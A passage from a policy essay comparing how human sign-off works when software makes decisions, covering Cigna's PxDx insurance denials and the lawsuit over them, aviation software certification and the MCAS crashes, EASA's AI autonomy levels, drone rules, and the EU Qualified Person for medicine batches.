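Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes much of the opposition to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but the state's own clinical experts agreed with them that flecainide should come off the list.

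Utah's slides include an alternative called collaborative practice, in which AI works under a physician's oversight. This would keep a licensed person answerable for the software without treating the software as a doctor. But Oskowitz hopes AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients than today, and a doctor with that many could hardly check more than a small sample of the software's work.

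## Health insurance denials: doctors who sign what software has decided

Utah's agreement with Doctronic removes the doctor's signature in stages, whereas American health insurers have mostly kept a doctor's signature on denials, even where software does nearly all the work. Cigna is a good test of what that signature achieves, because journalists obtained records of how quickly its doctors were signing.

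American health plans generally pay only for "medically necessary" care. The insurer judges this before treatment (prior authorisation) or afterwards, when the bill arrives. At Cigna and other insurers, a nurse can approve payment. Many states require a doctor to make the final decision on a denial because the consequences for patients are serious, according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Regulators told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, read the insurer's coverage policy and apply medical expertise.

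### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), uses a list that pairs each test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Software compares the codes on a bill with the list, and Cigna pays automatically if they match. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, who signs the denial. Formally, the director is a human in the loop.

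In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told them. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, 121,000 of them by one director, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors" and said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. A doctor's office that used the wrong code can correct it and resubmit. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers said that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.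 They also said the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

If the 94% figure held in early 2022, the software sorted about 5 million claims in those two months and paid most of them faster than any doctor could have. That speed is a fair defence of the software, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature was for. A doctor who sees only the codes and the policy can confirm a mismatch, but the software had already found it.

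The case of Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, shows how reading the patient's file can change a decision. A $350 blood test found that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

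Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older and disabled people) appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials was probably well below 80%.

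### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They said software had decided whether their care was necessary, although their policies promised that a medical director would decide. Cigna answered that its doctors were using the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that if a plan requires a medical director to decide, it isn't enough that the director "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision.

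At this stage, the judge asked only whether the patients had stated a plausible claim, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains. He has not decided whether Cigna did what they allege. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money. So patients may be able to show that nobody properly reviewed their insurance claims even if they cannot show that Cigna should have paid them.

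Three of the six original plaintiffs dropped out because Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims, and a fourth left in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed the same month, that the remaining plaintiffs have until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

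### What the newer rules ask of the reviewer

California already allowed only a doctor or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) adds that software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. It also requires the professional to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The denial letter must give clinical reasons, and the treating doctor's copy must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

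California's law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" used for these reviews. Cigna maintains that PxDx involves no algorithm or AI, only "simple sorting technology", but that would make no difference under the California law. American bank regulators, by contrast, left simple deterministic programs out of their model guidance.

The state can fine an insurer for each failure, and a wilful violation can be a crime. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials one doctor may sign. A doctor who opens each file for five seconds could claim to have considered it, and a regulator would need the insurer's computer logs to show otherwise.

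Other states have different rules. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, but an insurer might satisfy that rule by having a person quickly click to approve it. Texas forbids an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona's law comes closest to prohibiting what ProPublica described. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. None of these laws binds employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and such employers cover most Americans who have insurance through work.

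The federal government has brought AI into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and covers procedures that officials consider prone to waste, such as certain steroid injections and nerve stimulators. Private companies use AI to help review prior authorisation requests. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to conduct a medical review before the company refuses a request, but the company can dismiss a request with missing details without such a review. The company must explain a refusal in detail and accept unlimited resubmissions. When resubmitting, the treating doctor can ask to speak to a reviewer with expertise in the condition. The company normally has three days to decide, or two if the case is urgent.

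The companies earn a share of the savings from refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, they earn nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, receive only one payment per patient for each service, and can lose money if audits find inaccurate decisions. These rules discourage refusals that a doctor will fight, but they do less to prevent wrong refusals that nobody challenges. Cigna's 5% estimate suggests there could be many of these.

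*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the pilot's first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20%, relative to states outside the pilot. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) also reports significant declines. Readers can't tell from these figures how much of the lost care was wasteful, or how often a doctor didn't request authorization.

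The pilot required a clinician for every refusal, but it still ran into problems. Doctors and patients called it "horrendous", according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) found widespread delays and reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of government records. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that between January and March, CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials.

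### How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Opening the file helps only if the doctor notices that the software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced did so only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

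Training in AI does not seem to stop doctors from following bad advice from software. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors also received advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the doctors who received sound advice scored 85%.

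Reviewers may do better if they decide on their own answer before seeing the software's. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment in only 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reached a similar conclusion in a study of 199 people choosing healthier meals. People relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it than when the AI's advice came with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which may be one reason few companies use them.

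The effort needed to correct an error also affects how well people check software. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling images. People who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. A medical director who can deny 50 claims with one click, but must open a file to approve one, faces much the same temptation to accept the software's decision.

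None of these experiments tested insurance doctors, whose employers also have an interest in the answer. But the participants had time to look at each case, so anyone who signs in batches probably does worse than they did.

### The arithmetic of review

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. For a simple claim, ten minutes seems a reasonable time for a doctor to open the file, read the test result and the treating doctor's notes, and compare them with the policy. The table is based on each doctor working 320 hours over the two months and only reviewing claims.

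| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | Less than one |
| 2 minutes | 10,000 | 31 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 |

At ten minutes a claim, one doctor can review 48 a day. The director who denied 121,000 claims averaged about 3,000 per working day.

Cigna would probably not have hired 156 doctors. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test, which it had been paying for without review, to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, according to ProPublica. Former executives said that a denial reviewed in the usual way, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. At that cost, denying the test would have been more expensive than paying for it.

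A serious review requirement therefore also raises the cost of each denial. Insurers would stop contesting many inexpensive claims, including some for useless tests, and their customers would pay for those through premiums. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, defends the system on roughly these grounds, arguing that everyone gains when insurers deny unneeded care.

### Whom the signature protects

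Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. The requirement then legitimises a faulty system, because officials can cite the human oversight and stop asking whether the software should be used at all. Before an agency adopts the software, Green would require it to show evidence that its oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

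Cigna is a private company, but its defence in court fits his argument well. It cited the doctors' role as proof that it had kept its promise to patients.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned with the person who signs. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human, even one who had little control, can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators faulted the operators, who had relied on a light that seemed to show a valve was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

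Medical directors at Cigna were in a somewhat similar position. Executives designed PxDx, a former official said the company's lawyers had approved it, and managers sent directors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared. Another Cigna doctor, who reviewed more serious cases, faced dismissal if she didn't work faster, according to the article republished by PNHP. Yet the letters carried the directors' names, and reporters published three of those names with their case totals. The directors haven't been a complete crumple zone for Cigna, though, since the patients are suing the company and not its doctors.

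The lawsuit also provides a counterargument to Green. The surviving claim for breach of duty rests on the promise that a medical director would decide. Without that promise, Cigna could have openly let the software deny claims, and the patients would have had fewer grounds to sue. A promise of human sign-off can therefore give a court something to enforce even when the sign-off is a formality, although in this case the trial would come more than four years after the patients sued.

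Better design could make the doctor's signature more meaningful. The experiments suggest that doctors should record their own view before seeing the software's, and that a denial should take at least as much effort as an approval. Requiring written reasons for denials would add effort, provided the doctor has to cite something from the patient's file, since a program can easily fill in a standard paragraph. A cap of around 48 denials a day would be easy to audit. Insurers could also plant claims that the software has wrongly flagged and count how many each doctor catches, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners.

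Sampling makes better use of scarce doctors. The 100 hours that Cigna's directors spent clicking would have been enough for 600 ten-minute reviews of randomly chosen denials, which would estimate the share of wrong ones to within about four percentage points. If 15% were wrong, the insurer could correct its list and reopen old claims. But patients whose claims aren't sampled benefit only if the insurer acts on the result, and California's law requires a reviewer for every denial. Sampling would work best if someone the insurer doesn't employ used it to check the reviewers. CMS's audits of the WISeR companies are meant to do something like this.

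## Aircraft: approved software, the engineers who vouch for it and the pilot in command

Software flies an airliner for most of a typical flight, and nobody approves its decisions one by one. Instead, engineers and officials approve the aircraft's design, including its software, before it carries passengers, and a pilot in command takes responsibility for each flight. Most of the checking happens years before the flight, unlike at a health insurer, where a doctor signs claims one at a time, often knowing little about them.

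### How the severity of a failure sets the work

Engineers start by asking what would happen if a function failed. For large aircraft, regulators sort failures into five classes and set a maximum average probability for the serious ones. DO-178C, a software standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, then gives the software a level from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those someone other than the author must check.

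| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | One in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew that may not cope | One in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | One in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
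| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | One in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, which leaves one in a billion flight hours for each. For the simplest small piston aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts one in a million.

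Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft roughly 340,000 years of nonstop flying. DO-178C therefore sets rules for how software is developed and tested instead of measuring how often it fails. For levels A to C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement, then test the code against the requirements. At level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

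Suppose one requirement is that an alarm must sound when cabin pressure falls to that of the air at 10,000 feet. A tester simulates 9,900 feet and checks that the alarm stays silent, then simulates 10,100 feet and checks that it sounds. If a programmer has added a line that mutes the alarm after a minute, a reviewer should find that no requirement calls for it and have it removed.

Aviation's quantitative safety thresholds are failure probabilities for the aircraft's systems. Engineers can estimate these probabilities for a pump or a sensor that wears out, but nobody knows them for software, so DO-178 uses the number of objectives the software must meet instead. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is therefore only partly right to cite DO-178 and the system-level standard above it as proof that regulators can set verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds for highly complex systems.

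The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accept DO-178C as one way to comply with binding safety rules. It is not itself law, but nearly all developers of airborne software use it.

### Who finds that the design complies

An American manufacturer must certify to the FAA that its design meets the rules. Before the FAA issues a type certificate, which covers the whole design, someone must examine the evidence and agree that the design complies. This is called finding compliance. The FAA has far too few engineers to do all of this, so Congress lets it delegate. The FAA authorises individual engineers, called designees, to approve particular kinds of technical data. It also authorises units inside large companies, whose members act for the FAA while the company pays their salaries.

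In Europe, EASA approves the design organisation itself. Within the organisation, verification engineers check pieces of the design that they did not produce and sign that they comply. The organisation then declares that the whole product complies. EASA decides which parts to examine directly, based on risk.

Both signatures cover a specific version of the design. When a supplier changes approved software, it must analyse what the change could affect and repeat that part of the work. European companies can approve minor changes themselves but generally have to submit major ones to the authority, without the advance approval that an American medical device maker can get through a change plan.

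### What the pilot in command answers for

American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. In an emergency, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. Before an American airline's domestic flight departs, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground both sign a release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The FAA can suspend or revoke the licence of a pilot who acts carelessly.

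The captain's signature covers the flight as a whole, not each movement the autopilot makes. For much of the journey the captain is a "human on the loop", who supervises the software and has the authority to step in. That authority is of little use if the captain doesn't know what the software does or has only seconds to work it out.

### MCAS: approved software that acted unasked

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots, so the software made the decision, although a very simple one.

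Two of these aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, MCAS acted repeatedly on false readings from a single sensor. The crew of the first aircraft countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

The software did what Boeing had specified, so tracing the code to its requirements would not have revealed the problem. Boeing had made its worst mistake earlier, when it rated the severity of an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because the certification rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar fault and described the result as catastrophic.

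Delegation made the mistake harder to catch. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about this change. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the unit that acted for the FAA. A House committee concluded that some members of the unit had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so captains had final authority over an aircraft with a function most of them had never heard of.

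After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive suggested that the crews had not completely followed the procedures for such a fault, which fits Elish's account of the moral crumple zone. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Engineers' signatures on compliance documents show who vouched for what, but they did not lead to a conviction in this case.

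Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who joins such a unit at a maker of large aircraft, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with the unit's members. It may not delegate the approval of a critical system until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that operates a function needed to control the aircraft, or changes its path or speed, without a command from the crew. This duty applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

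Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The results of the reforms to delegation are less clear. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that members of Boeing's unit could still face retaliation. The FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX itself since 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again.

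### Emergency autoland: software that takes over from the pilot

In 2020 the FAA first approved Autoland, a system that the electronics company Garmin makes for small aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can engage by itself when the pilot seems unable to respond. It picks an airport based on runway length, weather, fuel and terrain, and announces the emergency by radio. It then lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

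Autoland first did this from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically because of the pressure loss. It transmitted a message to air traffic controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the aircraft's operator both pilots were conscious and chose to leave it on. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

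Legally, one of the two remained pilot in command throughout and could have disconnected the system with a button. They approved the software's decision by not overruling it. If they had been unconscious, nobody could have overruled it, and the only approval left would have been that of the design. That seems acceptable because a small aircraft with no conscious pilot will almost certainly crash without the system. The same argument would be much weaker for using the system on every flight, and one successful landing is far too little evidence to support doing so.

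Boeing might have designed MCAS more like Autoland, which displays what it is doing, speaks to the people on board and is easy to stop. Instead, MCAS acted silently and against pilots who were able to fly the plane.

### Why learned software doesn't fit

In both cases, engineers wrote the rules the software followed. In machine learning, developers choose examples and a training method, and the training process sets the numbers inside the model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this breaks the chain from requirement to code. All three work for aircraft and avionics makers, so they have an interest in getting such software approved, but regulators largely agree with their explanation.

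Suppose a neural network has to find runways in pictures from a camera on an aircraft's nose. The developers can write a requirement that it detect a runway from three miles away, but they cannot tell which requirement a given number in the network serves, so they cannot identify and remove numbers that serve none. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) likewise finds that two-way tracing fails for neural networks.

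Ordinary measures of test coverage also fail for neural networks. In conventional software, a tester who has run only 60% of the code knows that the other 40% could behave unexpectedly. But every part of a neural network is involved in processing every picture. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore produce 100% coverage, even though the tester has learned almost nothing about what the network will do with the next picture.

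*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also describes a mismatch in the order of work. Under DO-178C, developers plan, specify, write and verify in phases, whereas a machine-learning team trains a model, looks at its errors, changes the data and trains it again. Engineers can partly avoid the problem by surrounding the network with conventional software that checks its output, much as UpDoc's fixed calculator limits what its conversational agent can do. This works best where a simple program can recognise a bad answer, such as a recommended altitude outside the aircraft's limits. Checking that a shape in the fog is a runway is much harder.

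Statistical testing is another option, far more realistic for less serious failures. For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, 300,000 hours without a failure would give 95% confidence, and a hundred test systems could log that in about four months. The result holds only if the tests resemble real flights, which is hard to guarantee for a network that may react badly to unfamiliar weather. Still, the feasibility of such testing makes a limit at level C, which both European and international drafters have chosen for now, look reasonable.

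### EASA's levels and its first proposal

EASA classifies AI by how much it does without a person. The main levels come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, and the sublevels come from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the agency's plans. The examples are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts old flight data |
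| 1A | Assists a person | Highlights other aircraft on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Ranks airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person, acting under oversight | Flies a diversion that the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person, acting under oversight | Works out a new route with the pilot and shares the tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Flies a cargo aircraft while someone watches from the ground |
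| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Flies with no link to a person |

Autoland does roughly what a Level 3A system would do, so conventional software can already have more authority in an emergency than EASA is yet prepared to give machine-learning software.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are its attempt to translate the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. The Act requires lawmakers to take those requirements into account in aviation rules, but does not impose them directly on aircraft. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, according to the announcement reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

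A developer of the airport-ranking program in the table would have to define the conditions in which it may be used, such as the types of aircraft and the region. The training and test data would have to represent those conditions and be independent of each other. The developer would also have to assess the risks before asking for approval, explain the rankings in a form pilots can use, set measurable performance indicators and keep records for investigators. The model could not learn in flight, and any update would go through a documented change process, so each approved version would stay fixed.

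If the program could also fly the diversion, it would move to Level 2. The crew would then need a workable role, which EASA says includes training, alerts, and ways to override the software and recover when it fails. The agency told the Asian and Pacific regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

EASA adjusts the work to the level of authority and the severity of a failure. Under the earlier guidance on which it based the proposal, it will at first accept no machine-learning component that needs level A or B assurance. A developer cannot avoid this limit by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

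The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks even this could go too far. It told Halldale that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority", and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Its concern about opaque systems is reasonable, but its position, taken literally, would also count against Autoland, which pilots have good reason to want.

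The first proposal excludes generative AI. EASA intends to add it later but has already begun looking at such systems. In September the agency held a public contest for aviation AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the ten finalists included a program that helps crews organise information and compare options in flight. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker, which would keep the program at Level 1.

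EASA has also begun work on higher autonomy. The draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released for comment in June adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules). The paper is technical guidance, not a rule. In it, EASA asks other regulators who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation", but doesn't answer the question itself. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that the agency expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and Level 3B systems only around 2050. Those dates look slow compared with the pace of AI, though aircraft designs stay in service for decades.

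EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each part of aviation. As of September, it had published neither that proposal nor its responses to comments on the first, for which the comment period closed in March. Meanwhile, EASA can approve individual products by attaching special conditions, as it was already doing when it published its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The roadmap also notes that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards AI based on explicit knowledge, which is easier to trace.

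### The joint standard and the FAA's case-by-case approach

American and European regulators hope that industry will write the equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning. SAE International, an engineering society, has been working on one since 2019 with EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment. It will be called ARP6983 in the American edition and ED-324 in the European one.

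According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Engineers still have to assess how severe a failure would be, and they cannot use the standard if that severity calls for more than level C. The standard relies on control of the data, the training process and the measured performance instead of tracing every number in a network. The first issue also excludes information security and human factors, although MCAS showed how much can depend on a wrong assumption about pilots.

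The first round of voting produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027. A standard covering language models that plan and use tools would presumably come later still.

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the agency starts with models that no longer learn and with uses where a failure would do little harm. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person and says designers and developers must be accountable, which makes the first of aviation's two signatures the more important one.

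Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, brought the FAA a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function, which only advises, so the pilot makes every decision. Collins described the network's design, conditions for use, training data and test results. The FAA agreed, in a document called an issue paper, on what evidence would show compliance.

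Choosing level D limited the danger and also largely avoided the hardest problem with learned software, because DO-178C does not require developers to trace level D software down to the code. The agreement shows that the FAA can approve a neural network, but not how it would approve one whose mistakes could injure people.

### Part 108: an organisation in place of a pilot

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under rules called Part 107. The pilot, or a network of observers, must be able to see the drone throughout the flight unless the FAA grants a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Each drone must have a certified remote pilot in command, who can fly only one at a time. A company flying 40 drones at once therefore needs 40 pilots, even if software does nearly all the flying.

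In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. According to AirData, which sells software to drone operators, the rules would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds, compared with 55 under Part 107. The main change for accountability is that flights would no longer have a pilot in command who answers for them. The organisation operating the drones would hold a permit or certificate and be responsible for its operations. It would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee all its flights, and flight coordinators to watch the drones and step in if necessary. None of them would need a pilot's licence.

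Design approval would change too. The manufacturer would test the drone against industry standards that the FAA accepts and declare that it complies. The FAA could accept or reject the declaration, but it would not issue a type certificate.

Suppose one coordinator is watching 20 delivery drones when the wind rises, and the software reroutes six of them over a crowded park. Under Part 107, each drone would have a pilot who had to decide whether the new route was safe. Under Part 108, the coordinator might have a few seconds for each. If the coordinator missed the change, the FAA would look at the company's procedures, its training and how many drones it had assigned to one person. This resembles the British approach to finance, though the supervisor would not have to be a senior executive.

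That is probably more honest than naming a pilot who never touches the controls. It also gives the company reason to set a sensible workload, because it cannot easily blame the coordinator. But the coordinator lacks a pilot in command's legal authority to refuse to fly, so a company that wanted to deliver more parcels might find a coordinator easier to overrule.

The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to these drones in some circumstances, except near airports and in certain other areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Pilots would have difficulty giving way to small drones they cannot see. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions.

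On 3 December 2026 the final rule was still under review at the White House's regulatory office, where it had been since 10 July. By law, the FAA must issue it by 7 December. The agency published the proposal about eleven months late. AirData expects operators to have roughly another year to comply fully after the final rule appears.

### Software on the ground

DO-178C covers software on board aircraft. Air traffic control systems have their own standards, but much of the other software that affects a flight runs only in airline offices.

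A program may calculate an airliner's route and fuel, but the dispatcher and the captain have to sign the release, and either can refuse. The sign-off rules cover maintenance planning less well. Mechanics sign for the work they have done, and the airline is responsible for keeping its aircraft airworthy, but nobody has to approve the planning software the way the FAA approves an autopilot.

Suppose an airline's AI agent plans each night's maintenance for 200 aircraft. The approved maintenance programme requires staff to inspect a fuel pump every 600 flight hours. One pump has reached 540 hours and its sensor readings look healthy, so the agent moves the inspection to the following week, when the pump should be at 590. The agent needs nobody's permission because the new date is within the limit. But if it has misread the records and the pump is at 570 hours, the inspection will be late. No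 mechanic on duty that night signs for the pump, because they sign only for the tasks on their list.

A separate program that counts flight hours may catch the error, and the airline remains responsible if nothing does. Still, the mechanic's signature protects passengers from work done badly but not from work the agent left out.

Europe may close part of this gap. EASA's terms of reference for its AI rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include the continuing airworthiness regulation among those EASA intends to amend and list maintenance organisations among the affected parties. Waller's 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual inspection and troubleshooting among the uses of AI in maintenance.

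EASA has also suggested a test for whether AI tools that approved organisations use need formal qualification, meaning evidence that people can rely on them. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on that output for safety without such a check. The test would also apply to AI that helps engineers prepare certification evidence, as one of the finalists in EASA's contest does. An engineer who signs a compliance document after reading only the AI's summary would be relying on unchecked output.

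The airline could have a planner recheck every date from the maintenance agent against the records. With 200 aircraft a night, the planner would be doing most of the work the airline bought the agent to avoid, so the airline would have good reason to seek qualification for the agent instead. But neither EASA's first proposal nor the draft joint standard yet includes a way to qualify an agent built on a language model.

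## Medicines manufacturing: the qualified person who releases each batch

In the European Union, a named individual called the Qualified Person must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer may sell it. Until then, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine. This certification is required even though regulators have already approved the product and its factory. Aviation authorities, by contrast, approve a design once and then rely on that approval for every flight.

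### What the Qualified Person vouches for

Every company licensed to manufacture medicines in the EU must name at least one Qualified Person, according to *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* by the training organisation ECA. EU law generally requires the person to have a degree of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and two years' experience at a licensed manufacturer.

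Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the Qualified Person is responsible for ensuring that each batch complies with national law, the product's marketing authorisation, and the rules for making and testing medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP). The Qualified Person's certificate covers only this compliance. The company that holds the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the drug's safety and effectiveness.

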